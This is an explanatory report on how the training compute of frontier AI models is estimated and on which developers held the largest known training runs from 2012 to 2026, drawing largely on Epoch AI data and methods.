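# The largest AI training runs by developer, and how concentrated frontier compute has become, 2012 to 2026

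## How a developer's largest training run is estimated

An AI training run is the computation that turns data into a working model. The developer starts with a neural network whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, are set at random. Software then repeatedly feeds the network text, images or other examples, measures how badly it predicts them, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, until the data or the budget runs out. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for months. The few organisations that can pay for this are chiefly Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and a handful of Chinese companies. Most of them now publish little about how much computation they use, so the public record depends on outside estimates, mainly those of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

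### Reading the numbers

Researchers measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Chip makers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can perform per second.

People track training compute because it is a rough guide to ability across very different models. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP. Lawmakers also use compute, as in the European Union's AI Act, which has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

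The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore thirty times as large as one of 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth per year means 25-fold growth over two years and 125-fold over three. Over three years, the low end of the interval gives 64-fold growth and the high end gives 216-fold.

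### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI finds models for its database in papers, company announcements, leaderboards and news coverage. *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, covered 3,731 models in late 2026 and showed a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%.

Epoch sorts the models into overlapping groups. The first is "notable" models. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance or comparable historical significance. It also qualifies if its training compute cost more than $1 million or 1% of the dearest model to date, whichever is greater, and Epoch's staff can add others at their discretion. (The database's main page still gives the citation bar as 1,000.)

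Epoch AI currently defines a "frontier" model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The compute needed to qualify rises as training runs grow, and a model still counts as frontier after larger ones push it out of the top ten. An older definition included only the top five, and the field guide still has that wording, so counts of frontier models from different dates may not be comparable.

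The third group, "large-scale" models, has a fixed minimum of 10^23 FLOP. Models no longer have to be exceptionally large to reach it. In a table of open models in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters comes to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Epoch AI says its database covers language and vision models since 2018 most thoroughly, with thinner coverage for 2010 to 2018 and sparse coverage before that. Prominent releases are added within days, but obscure ones can take months. Some models in the database are clearly very large but have no compute estimate. In a search that ran to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 public models that it believed had reached 10^25 FLOP, but gave no figure for eight of them. It could not rule out that another 22 had also reached that level. Runs that companies never announce do not appear at all, so "largest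 run" in this report means the largest known run.

### Counting operations, counting chips, reading test scores

If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI records that number. If not, Epoch's *Estimation* describes how to work it out, preferably by counting the operations.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network first makes a forward pass to produce a prediction. Every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is 2 FLOP per parameter. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts its cost at about twice that of the forward pass, because each layer needs two calculations of the same size, one for its own parameters and one for the signal it hands back to the layer before. Two FLOP forward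 and four backward make six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens are counted each time. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula counts only the active parameters. The formula is an approximation, and other ways of counting give somewhat different answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens, *UberWeb* gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of models, gives 9.5 × 10^23.

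The second method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that goes into useful training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch treats 30–50% as typical for large runs. The top speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the format can double or halve the estimate. Epoch counts every operation equally in the total, whatever the number format.

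When a developer discloses neither data nor hardware, compute has to be estimated from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using other models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by hiding the known models one at a time and predicting their compute from the rest. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method predicted 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen-2, which used 3.0 × 10^24, and 4.6 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24.

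Benchmark inference assumes that a model with undisclosed training compute needed about as much compute to reach its scores as models whose compute is known. Training methods improve, so the estimate tends to be too high for newer models. The assumption fails for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that early reasoning models scored on three science and mathematics tests as if they had received about ten times more compute in pre-training, the first, general stage of training on large datasets. Epoch therefore does not use benchmark inference for them.

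### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published almost everything an estimate needs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper by Meta's Llama Team, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The model is not a mixture of experts, so every parameter counts:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

This rounds to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reports. Epoch lists the same figure in its table *Compute-intensive models*, with the note "Stated in paper" and the same multiplication next to it. The match does little to test the formula, since Meta may well have used it too.

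The hardware offers a better one. The model card for the Llama 3.1 family, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the 405B model, or about 3,500 years on a single chip. In the main configuration, with about 16,000 chips, Meta measured 400 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, a utilisation of 41%. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (400 × 10^12) = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

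That is 17% more than the count of operations. Part of the gap probably comes from the formula, which leaves out work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. NVIDIA's count for this model, scaled up to 15.6 trillion tokens, is about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. Some chip time was also wasted. Meta logged 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and says only that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training.

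An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the measured speed would have had to assume 30–50% utilisation, giving an estimate between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 2.6 × 10^25 from benchmark scores alone, with this model's compute hidden. For a well-documented model, then, every method gives an estimate within a factor of about 1.5 of the published figure. Most of the recent leaders are much less well documented.

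### Confidence labels, and when a ranking is not settled

Each record in the database carries a label for its uncertainty. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals:

| Label | True value probably lies within | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | published figures, or one mild assumption such as utilisation |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | ambiguous details, such as an unknown number format |
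| Speculative | a factor of about 30 | plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

The factor applies both above and below the estimate. Each model gets one label for parameters, dataset size and compute, based on the least certain of the three, which is usually compute. The bands are also coarse. Llama 3.1 405B is labelled "Confident", which allows for an error of up to a factor of three, but its true figure is surely much closer to the estimate than that.

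In a hypothetical comparison, Lab A's largest run is estimated at 4 × 10^26 FLOP with the label "Confident", and Lab B's at 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the label "Likely". A chart would show Lab A with twice the compute, even though Lab B's interval (2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27) contains all of Lab A's (about 1.3 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27). If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in three chance that Lab B's run was larger. If both estimates were labelled "Confident", the chance that a twofold lead was wrong would still be nearly a quarter, falling to less than 1% for a tenfold lead.

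Errors of this kind can affect a ranking of developers by the size of their training runs. Compute grows fivefold per year, so the errors are too small to change the order of runs a few years apart. But rival companies' runs from the same year often differ by a factor of two or three, so their order may depend on what Epoch guessed about utilisation or training time.

### What the figure leaves out, and whose run it is

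Epoch AI counts only the compute for the final training run, the one that produced the released model. Before training the 405B model, Meta trained many small ones, with up to 16 billion parameters and up to 10^22 FLOP each, to decide how large the real one should be. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP excludes those smaller runs. In the companies Epoch AI examined, final runs used only a small fraction of research and development compute, so a company's total can rise while its largest run shrinks. Meta's figure also excludes post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Post-training is a much larger part of the work for some newer models.

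It is harder to decide whether to count the compute of a "teacher", a large model whose outputs developers often use to train a smaller one. *Scaling with Collapse* gives three totals for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google: 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training, 2.46 × 10^24 when the compute the teacher used to produce those outputs is added, and 5.80 × 10^24 when the teacher's own training is added too, more than four times the first figure. Epoch's rules include an earlier model's compute when the new model contains it as a component, but a teacher that only supplies data is not obviously a component. For rankings of largest runs, the main risk is that the developer never released the teacher, in which case its largest run is missing from the record.

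A training run is attributed to the developer that trained the model, even if it rented all its chips from a cloud company, as OpenAI largely did in 2024. A firm that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B is not credited with the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original, and Epoch AI does not count such variants as separate large models. When several developers make a model together, Epoch AI lists them all. The run belongs in each developer's history, but any total across developers should include it only once. The database records when a model was announced or released, which can be months after training ended.

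Runs are hardest to assign to a developer when labs have merged. Google had two separate research labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it combined them as Google DeepMind in April 2023. Epoch lists Google Brain, Google and Google DeepMind as distinct organisations, so a search for Google DeepMind misses earlier work by the others. It is fairest to credit each run before the merger to the lab that did it and later runs to Google DeepMind. Combining the two labs' earlier records would produce a smoother line for Google, but it would treat two teams that planned their runs separately as a single developer. xAI is now part of SpaceX and appears in newer Epoch data as SpaceXAI, but this is only a naming problem because its runs form one continuous series.

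## 2012 to 2023: from university labs to Google, OpenAI and Meta

Histories of modern AI usually begin with AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto that won an image-recognition contest in September 2012. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. In December 2023, Google DeepMind announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a language model that also accepts images. Its training took an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 100 million times as much as AlexNet's, which is an average increase of a little over fivefold per year.

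The table shows how the record for training compute rose in Epoch's list of notable models published since 2010. Each model in the table except AlexNet used more compute than any earlier model on that list.

| Published | Model | Developer | Domain | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2012 | Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner | Google | Images | 6.0 × 10^17 |
| Sep 2012 | AlexNet (not a record) | University of Toronto | Images | 4.7 × 10^17 |
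| Jan 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | Google | Language | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| Jun 2014 | SPPNet | Microsoft and two Chinese universities | Images | 3.4 × 10^18 |
| Sep 2014 | VGG16 | University of Oxford | Images | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Sep 2014 | Seq2Seq LSTM | Google | Translation | 5.6 × 10^19 |
| Dec 2014 | SNM-skip | Google | Language | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | DeepMind | Go | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| Jan 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind | Go | 1.9 × 10^21 |
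| Sep 2016 | GNMT | Google | Translation | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | Facebook (now Meta) | Images | 8.7 × 10^21 |
| Sep 2019 | Megatron-BERT | NVIDIA | Language | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| Oct 2019 | T5-11B | Google | Language | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Oct 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind | StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Language | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Language | 3.7 × 10^23 |
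| Sep 2021 | FLAN 137B | Google | Language | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | Language | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Language, images | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | Language, images | 5.0 × 10^25 |

The table leaves out Minerva (2022) and GPT-4 Turbo (2023), which each beat the previous record by less than 10%. AlexNet never held the record, because Google's feature learner had used slightly more compute in July 2012. Epoch AI estimates that two Google language models from 2007, which are too old for the table, used more compute than either.

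The FLAN entry is doubtful. Google made FLAN by further training the base model behind LaMDA, its dialogue system, yet Epoch lists LaMDA at only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If FLAN's true figure was close to that, Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA (8.6 × 10^23), would have taken the record in October 2021, followed in December by ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from the Chinese company Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory (1.0 × 10^24), and then by PaLM. Epoch did count Megatron-Turing among the record-breaking systems in a 2024 analysis of compute trends.

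### How universities lost the record

Universities set every training compute record on Epoch's list from 2010 until July 2012. After that, they held the record alone only once. VGG16, an image classifier from Oxford, led for six days in September 2014, until Google published a translation model trained with nearly five times the compute. University researchers still took part in some very large runs. RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook trained with the University of Washington in 2019, came within about 2% of the record at the time.

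In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied who built the top quarter of 650 notable models by compute, relative to other models of the same period. The share built by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of industry researchers have built most of these models since 2017, and their share reached about 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, 16 came from companies alone and one came from universities alone.

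The compute gap between industry and academia was much smaller in everyday research than in the largest training runs. In papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, groups with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other groups did. But the largest academic-led language model, ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model, even though its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

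Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the divide partly to money, but also to staff and access. A large cluster needs dedicated engineers, while PhD students often work alone or in small teams. Several of the leading industrial labs belonged to cloud companies that already had data centres. Academics also had less reason to pursue small improvements in well-explored areas. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips. The record passed that level in 2019. By April 2024, Rahman, Owen and You had confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, including 71 built by companies and two by universities (*Tracking large-scale AI models*, 2024). Most of the other eight were collaborations between companies and universities.

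### The AlphaGo outliers

Older versions of this record also included DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017 and successors to the Go programs in the table. Rahman and colleagues counted them as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. No language model reached that scale until 2020.

Their totals were so high because DeepMind used so much compute to produce the training data. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Before each move it ran its network about 1,600 times to explore possible continuations, which yielded only one position to learn from. The larger version played 29 million games. At around 200 moves per game and 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP per run of the network, self-play comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

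Learning from the games took far less compute than playing them. DeepMind updated the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. A forward and backward pass for one position takes about 10^11 FLOP, so the updates come to 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, exactly the figure Epoch AI now lists for AlphaGo Zero. It lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, and both figures are now below the one for AlphaGo Lee from the year before. Epoch AI has not explained the revision in its changelog, but the match suggests that the new figures leave out self-play. Whether to include self-play depends on how training compute is defined, as does whether to include the compute of a teacher model.

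Analysts who used the old figures got different trends depending on where AlphaGo Zero fell in their data. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had AlphaGo Zero near the end of their series, which made growth look steep, with compute doubling every 3.4 months. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov compared it with later models and concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues fitted a trend to the record-setting models of 2016 to 2022 with and without the two AlphaGo models. Compute doubled every 8.5 months with them (95% interval 2.3 to 19.3 months) and every 7.5 months without them. Leaving them out raised the share of variation explained by the line from 66% to 93%.

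The effect was still there in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. Training compute for frontier models grew 3.3-fold per year after about 2018 with the pair included and 4.2-fold without it, which over five years compounds to 390-fold and 1,300-fold. Over the whole period from 2010 to May 2024, growth was about 5.3-fold per year with or without the pair. Epoch preferred the fit that excluded the two models because most of their compute went into simulating games. That seems right for a trend meant to describe language models.

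### Google, OpenAI, Meta and the one-off entrants

**Google and DeepMind** set 12 of the 19 records in the table. Before the 2023 merger, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, set records only with game-playing systems. Its largest language models, Gopher (6.3 × 10^23) and Chinchilla (5.8 × 10^23), each used about a quarter of the compute of Google's PaLM. In May 2023 Google released PaLM 2, at 7.3 × 10^24, about a third of the estimate for GPT-4. Google regained the record with Gemini Ultra, which used 2.4 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra was trained on about 57,000 of Google's own chips, compared with 6,144 for PaLM, though Google did not publish the exact number.

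**OpenAI**'s first large training run was also for a game, a 2017 system that played Dota 2 and used 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP. The language model GPT-1 used only 1.8 × 10^19 in 2018, and GPT-2 used 1.9 × 10^21 the next year. OpenAI Five, a later Dota system, reached 6.7 × 10^22 in December 2019, and GPT-3 took the record five months later with 3.1 × 10^23. For the next two and a half years, no OpenAI model on Epoch's list exceeded GPT-3's compute by more than about a tenth. GPT-3.5 then reached 2.6 × 10^24 in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023 with about 68 times GPT-3's compute.

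Epoch AI lists 10,000 chips for GPT-3 and 25,000 for GPT-4, only a 2.5-fold increase. Faster chips, longer training and better utilisation must account for the remaining factor of about 27 in the growth of training compute. For the largest models in general, Epoch AI found that the number of chips had grown about 1.7-fold a year since 2018, training time 1.5-fold and chip speed 1.4-fold.

GPT-4's figure is much less certain than GPT-3's. It relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time, and Epoch AI labels it "Speculative", which allows for an error of about 30-fold in either direction.

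**Meta**, then called Facebook, held the record once, with an image classifier in 2018. Its language models came later and used less training compute than its rivals'. OPT-175B, released in May 2022, used 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and was the first model above 10^23 FLOP whose parameters anyone could download. Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, used 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/26 of the estimate for GPT-4. Meta did not come close to the record again until Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

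Other companies briefly led or came close. NVIDIA led for about a month in 2019. In August 2021 AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, trained a model with about a fifth more compute than GPT-3. That October, Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG used almost three times GPT-3's compute, on 4,480 chips, fewer than half as many as GPT-3. As late as November 2023, the start-up Inflection AI released Inflection-2, which used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, behind only OpenAI's GPT-4 models. None of these developers had another record by the end of 2023.

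### How fast each company's runs grew

In its 2024 analysis Epoch AI also fitted a growth rate to each of the three main companies:

| Company | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Jul 2012 to May 2024 | 5-fold | 4 to 6 |
| OpenAI | Aug 2017 to May 2024 | 5-fold | 3 to 10 |
| Meta | Jul 2015 to May 2024 | 7-fold | 5 to 10 |

The fits include every model that ranked among its company's ten largest when it was released. The Google DeepMind line combines models from Google, Google Brain and DeepMind, including those from before the merger. Epoch left out Anthropic because it had released too few models to show a trend.

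The data do not show that Meta's compute grew faster than OpenAI's or Google's, though a steady difference between fivefold and sevenfold annual growth would be large. Over five years, fivefold growth compounds to 3,100-fold and sevenfold growth to 16,800-fold. OpenAI's interval contains all of Meta's. Meta's and Google's intervals overlap less, but if their errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the ratio of Meta's growth rate to Google's has a 90% interval of about 0.9 to 2.3, which includes equal growth. Meta's interval may also be too narrow, because Epoch calls it a 90% interval in the text but an 80% interval in the appendix.

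The selection rule is another reason for caution, because it includes the first ten models a company releases, however small, and small early models can raise the estimated growth rate. Meta's largest run grew only about threefold per year, from 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP in May 2018 to 7.9 × 10^24 (Llama 3 70B) in April 2024. OpenAI's estimate also depends on which models are included. Using only its five flagship GPT models, Epoch got 10.9-fold growth per year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 63.

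For Google, a trend line with a break in 2018 did better on one statistical criterion but not in a test on held-out data, so Epoch kept the simple trend. It found no decisive evidence that growth sped up with Gemini Ultra.

### Projecting forward from GPT-3

Epoch then checked whether steady growth from GPT-3 would have led to the largest models of 2023. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the projection after t years is:

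3.1 × 10^23 × g^t

GPT-4 came out 2.8 years after GPT-3, and Gemini Ultra about 3.5 years after it.

| Model | At fourfold per year | At fivefold per year | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 4.0 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

Both estimates fall between the two projections, but the growth rates came from data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which weakens this as evidence. The growth rate also depends on the starting point. Starting from the old figure for AlphaGo Zero, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017, would imply growth of only 2.3-fold per year up to GPT-4.

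For a fairer test, Epoch AI repeated the fits with models from before GPT-3. Training compute had grown 3.2-fold per year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. A forecaster using those rates in mid-2020 would have expected 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP by the time of GPT-4, and 1.8 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP by the time of Gemini Ultra. The estimated training compute of each model falls within its range, but the range for Gemini Ultra spans a factor of 15.

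## 2024 to 2026: new leaders, and fewer published figures

Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record for 14 months. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3, whose training used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about nine times as much as Gemini's. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run. Over the same period the leading American companies published very little of the information needed to calculate training compute.

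### Each developer's largest known run

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The confidence labels also come from that list, and they don't correspond exactly to those in the main database. GPT-4, for example, is "Low-precision" in the list and "Speculative" in the database.

| Developer | Model | Released | FLOP | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
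| xAI | Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Scaled up from Grok 3 | No label |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 (probably too low) | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware and benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
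| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4-Plus | Aug 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | Jul 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Cluster details and benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | Jun 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | Apr 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
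| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens | Not in the list |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens | Not in the list |

The estimates in the last two rows come from the usual formula and the companies' own numbers: 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, and 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2. Both companies have since released newer models, so each estimate is a minimum for that company's largest training run.

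Meta's figure would be 5.2 × 10^25 if the table counted Llama 4 Behemoth, but Meta was still training that model when Epoch made its preliminary estimate. Google's figure is probably well below the compute used in its largest run. Epoch believed that Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but gave no figure for either.

The table also has nothing from after July 2025, so it leaves out GPT-6, Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable, and Meta's newest models. Epoch still ranked Grok 4 first in September 2026, so it had not credited any model released by then with a larger run. Grok 5 may still have been unfinished. Willison (2026) noted in May that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had written in a stock-market filing that Grok 5 was "currently being trained" at its Colossus II data centre.

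### How xAI took the record

xAI's previous model, Grok 2, had used about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, so its largest run grew roughly 15-fold in six months. Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch's data, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It was a big jump, but not far off the long-run trend. Fivefold annual growth from Gemini Ultra would have given about 3.3 × 10^26 by that date.

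Epoch AI estimated the Grok 3 figure from the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. It based its Grok 4 estimate of 246 million H100-hours on what it knew about Grok 3 and a further assumption about how much xAI had scaled up training. Epoch calls xAI's statements "often vague" and warns of significant uncertainty.

Epoch then used the H100-hours to estimate the cost of the run. At a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour per H100, the median estimate was $490 million. A second method spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, counted the share that the run used, and added the cost of electricity. It also gave $490 million. Both methods rely on the same figure of 246 million H100-hours, so their agreement is not evidence that this figure is right.

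The electricity estimate uses the same number. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch multiplied by 2.03 for the other equipment in the cluster, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three quarters because chips rarely run at full power:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

As a rough check on the FLOP figure, 5 × 10^26 FLOP spread over 246 million H100-hours is about 565 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 57% of the H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers, slightly above the usual 30–50%, or 29% with 8-bit numbers, slightly below it. At 30–50% of top speed, the same hours would yield between 2.6 × 10^26 and 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on the number format. Grok 4 could therefore have used less compute than the central estimate for Grok 3, although xAI would almost certainly still hold the record.

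Some people have estimated xAI's largest run at up to 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from autumn 2025, calls that claim dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10^26.

### The two figures for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month as Grok 3. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only about three times GPT-4, but that estimate is based on benchmark scores. To estimate what OpenAI spent on the run, Epoch instead used evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

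At 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26. The middle of the two ranges gives about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the benchmark figure, and about 185 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $370 million, which is consistent with Epoch's later remark that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4.

The hardware estimate is the better one. Epoch used it to calculate cost because Epoch had more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its FLOP. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing for its size. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. The benchmark method would underestimate the size of a model that performed disappointingly. A fourfold error is also within the range Epoch found when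 it tested the method.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less

OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT until GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. OpenAI has not published training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found that they could use far more compute in post-training by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI argues that tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and cost very little because post-training was so small. It estimates, from limited data, that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training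 compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques could match one with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

The techniques that let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run could have produced a still better model if applied to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch says OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare compute. The techniques needed a lot of experimentation and specially made data. Experiments on a large model are slow and expensive because the model has to work through long tasks as part of its training. Meanwhile Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could.

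Chips were also scarce. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly what the old pattern implied, would have used about half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed chips for its users and its experiments. He told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible". Continuing to increase training compute a hundredfold every two years would require ten times as many chips each year, and even a hundredfold increase every three years would require nearly five times as many.

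The case is indirect but persuasive, because the technical and commercial reasons support the same conclusion. It applies only to the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that began at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would be expensive. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good data or training tasks. However, Epoch's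 Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

GPT-6 has since come out, and the best public evidence about its training is OpenAI's measurements of perplexity rather than a compute figure. Perplexity is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports these measurements for text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

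In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes from the data that pre-training is still improving models. The data certainly count against the idea that it had stopped doing so. But larger runs, better algorithms and better training data (especially more code) would all lower perplexity, so we can't tell from the curve whether GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's prediction looks plausible but remains unconfirmed.

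### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. Shortly before the announcement, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* that training Mythos had used around 10^27 FLOP. If so, Mythos used twice as much training compute as Grok 4 and has held the record since.

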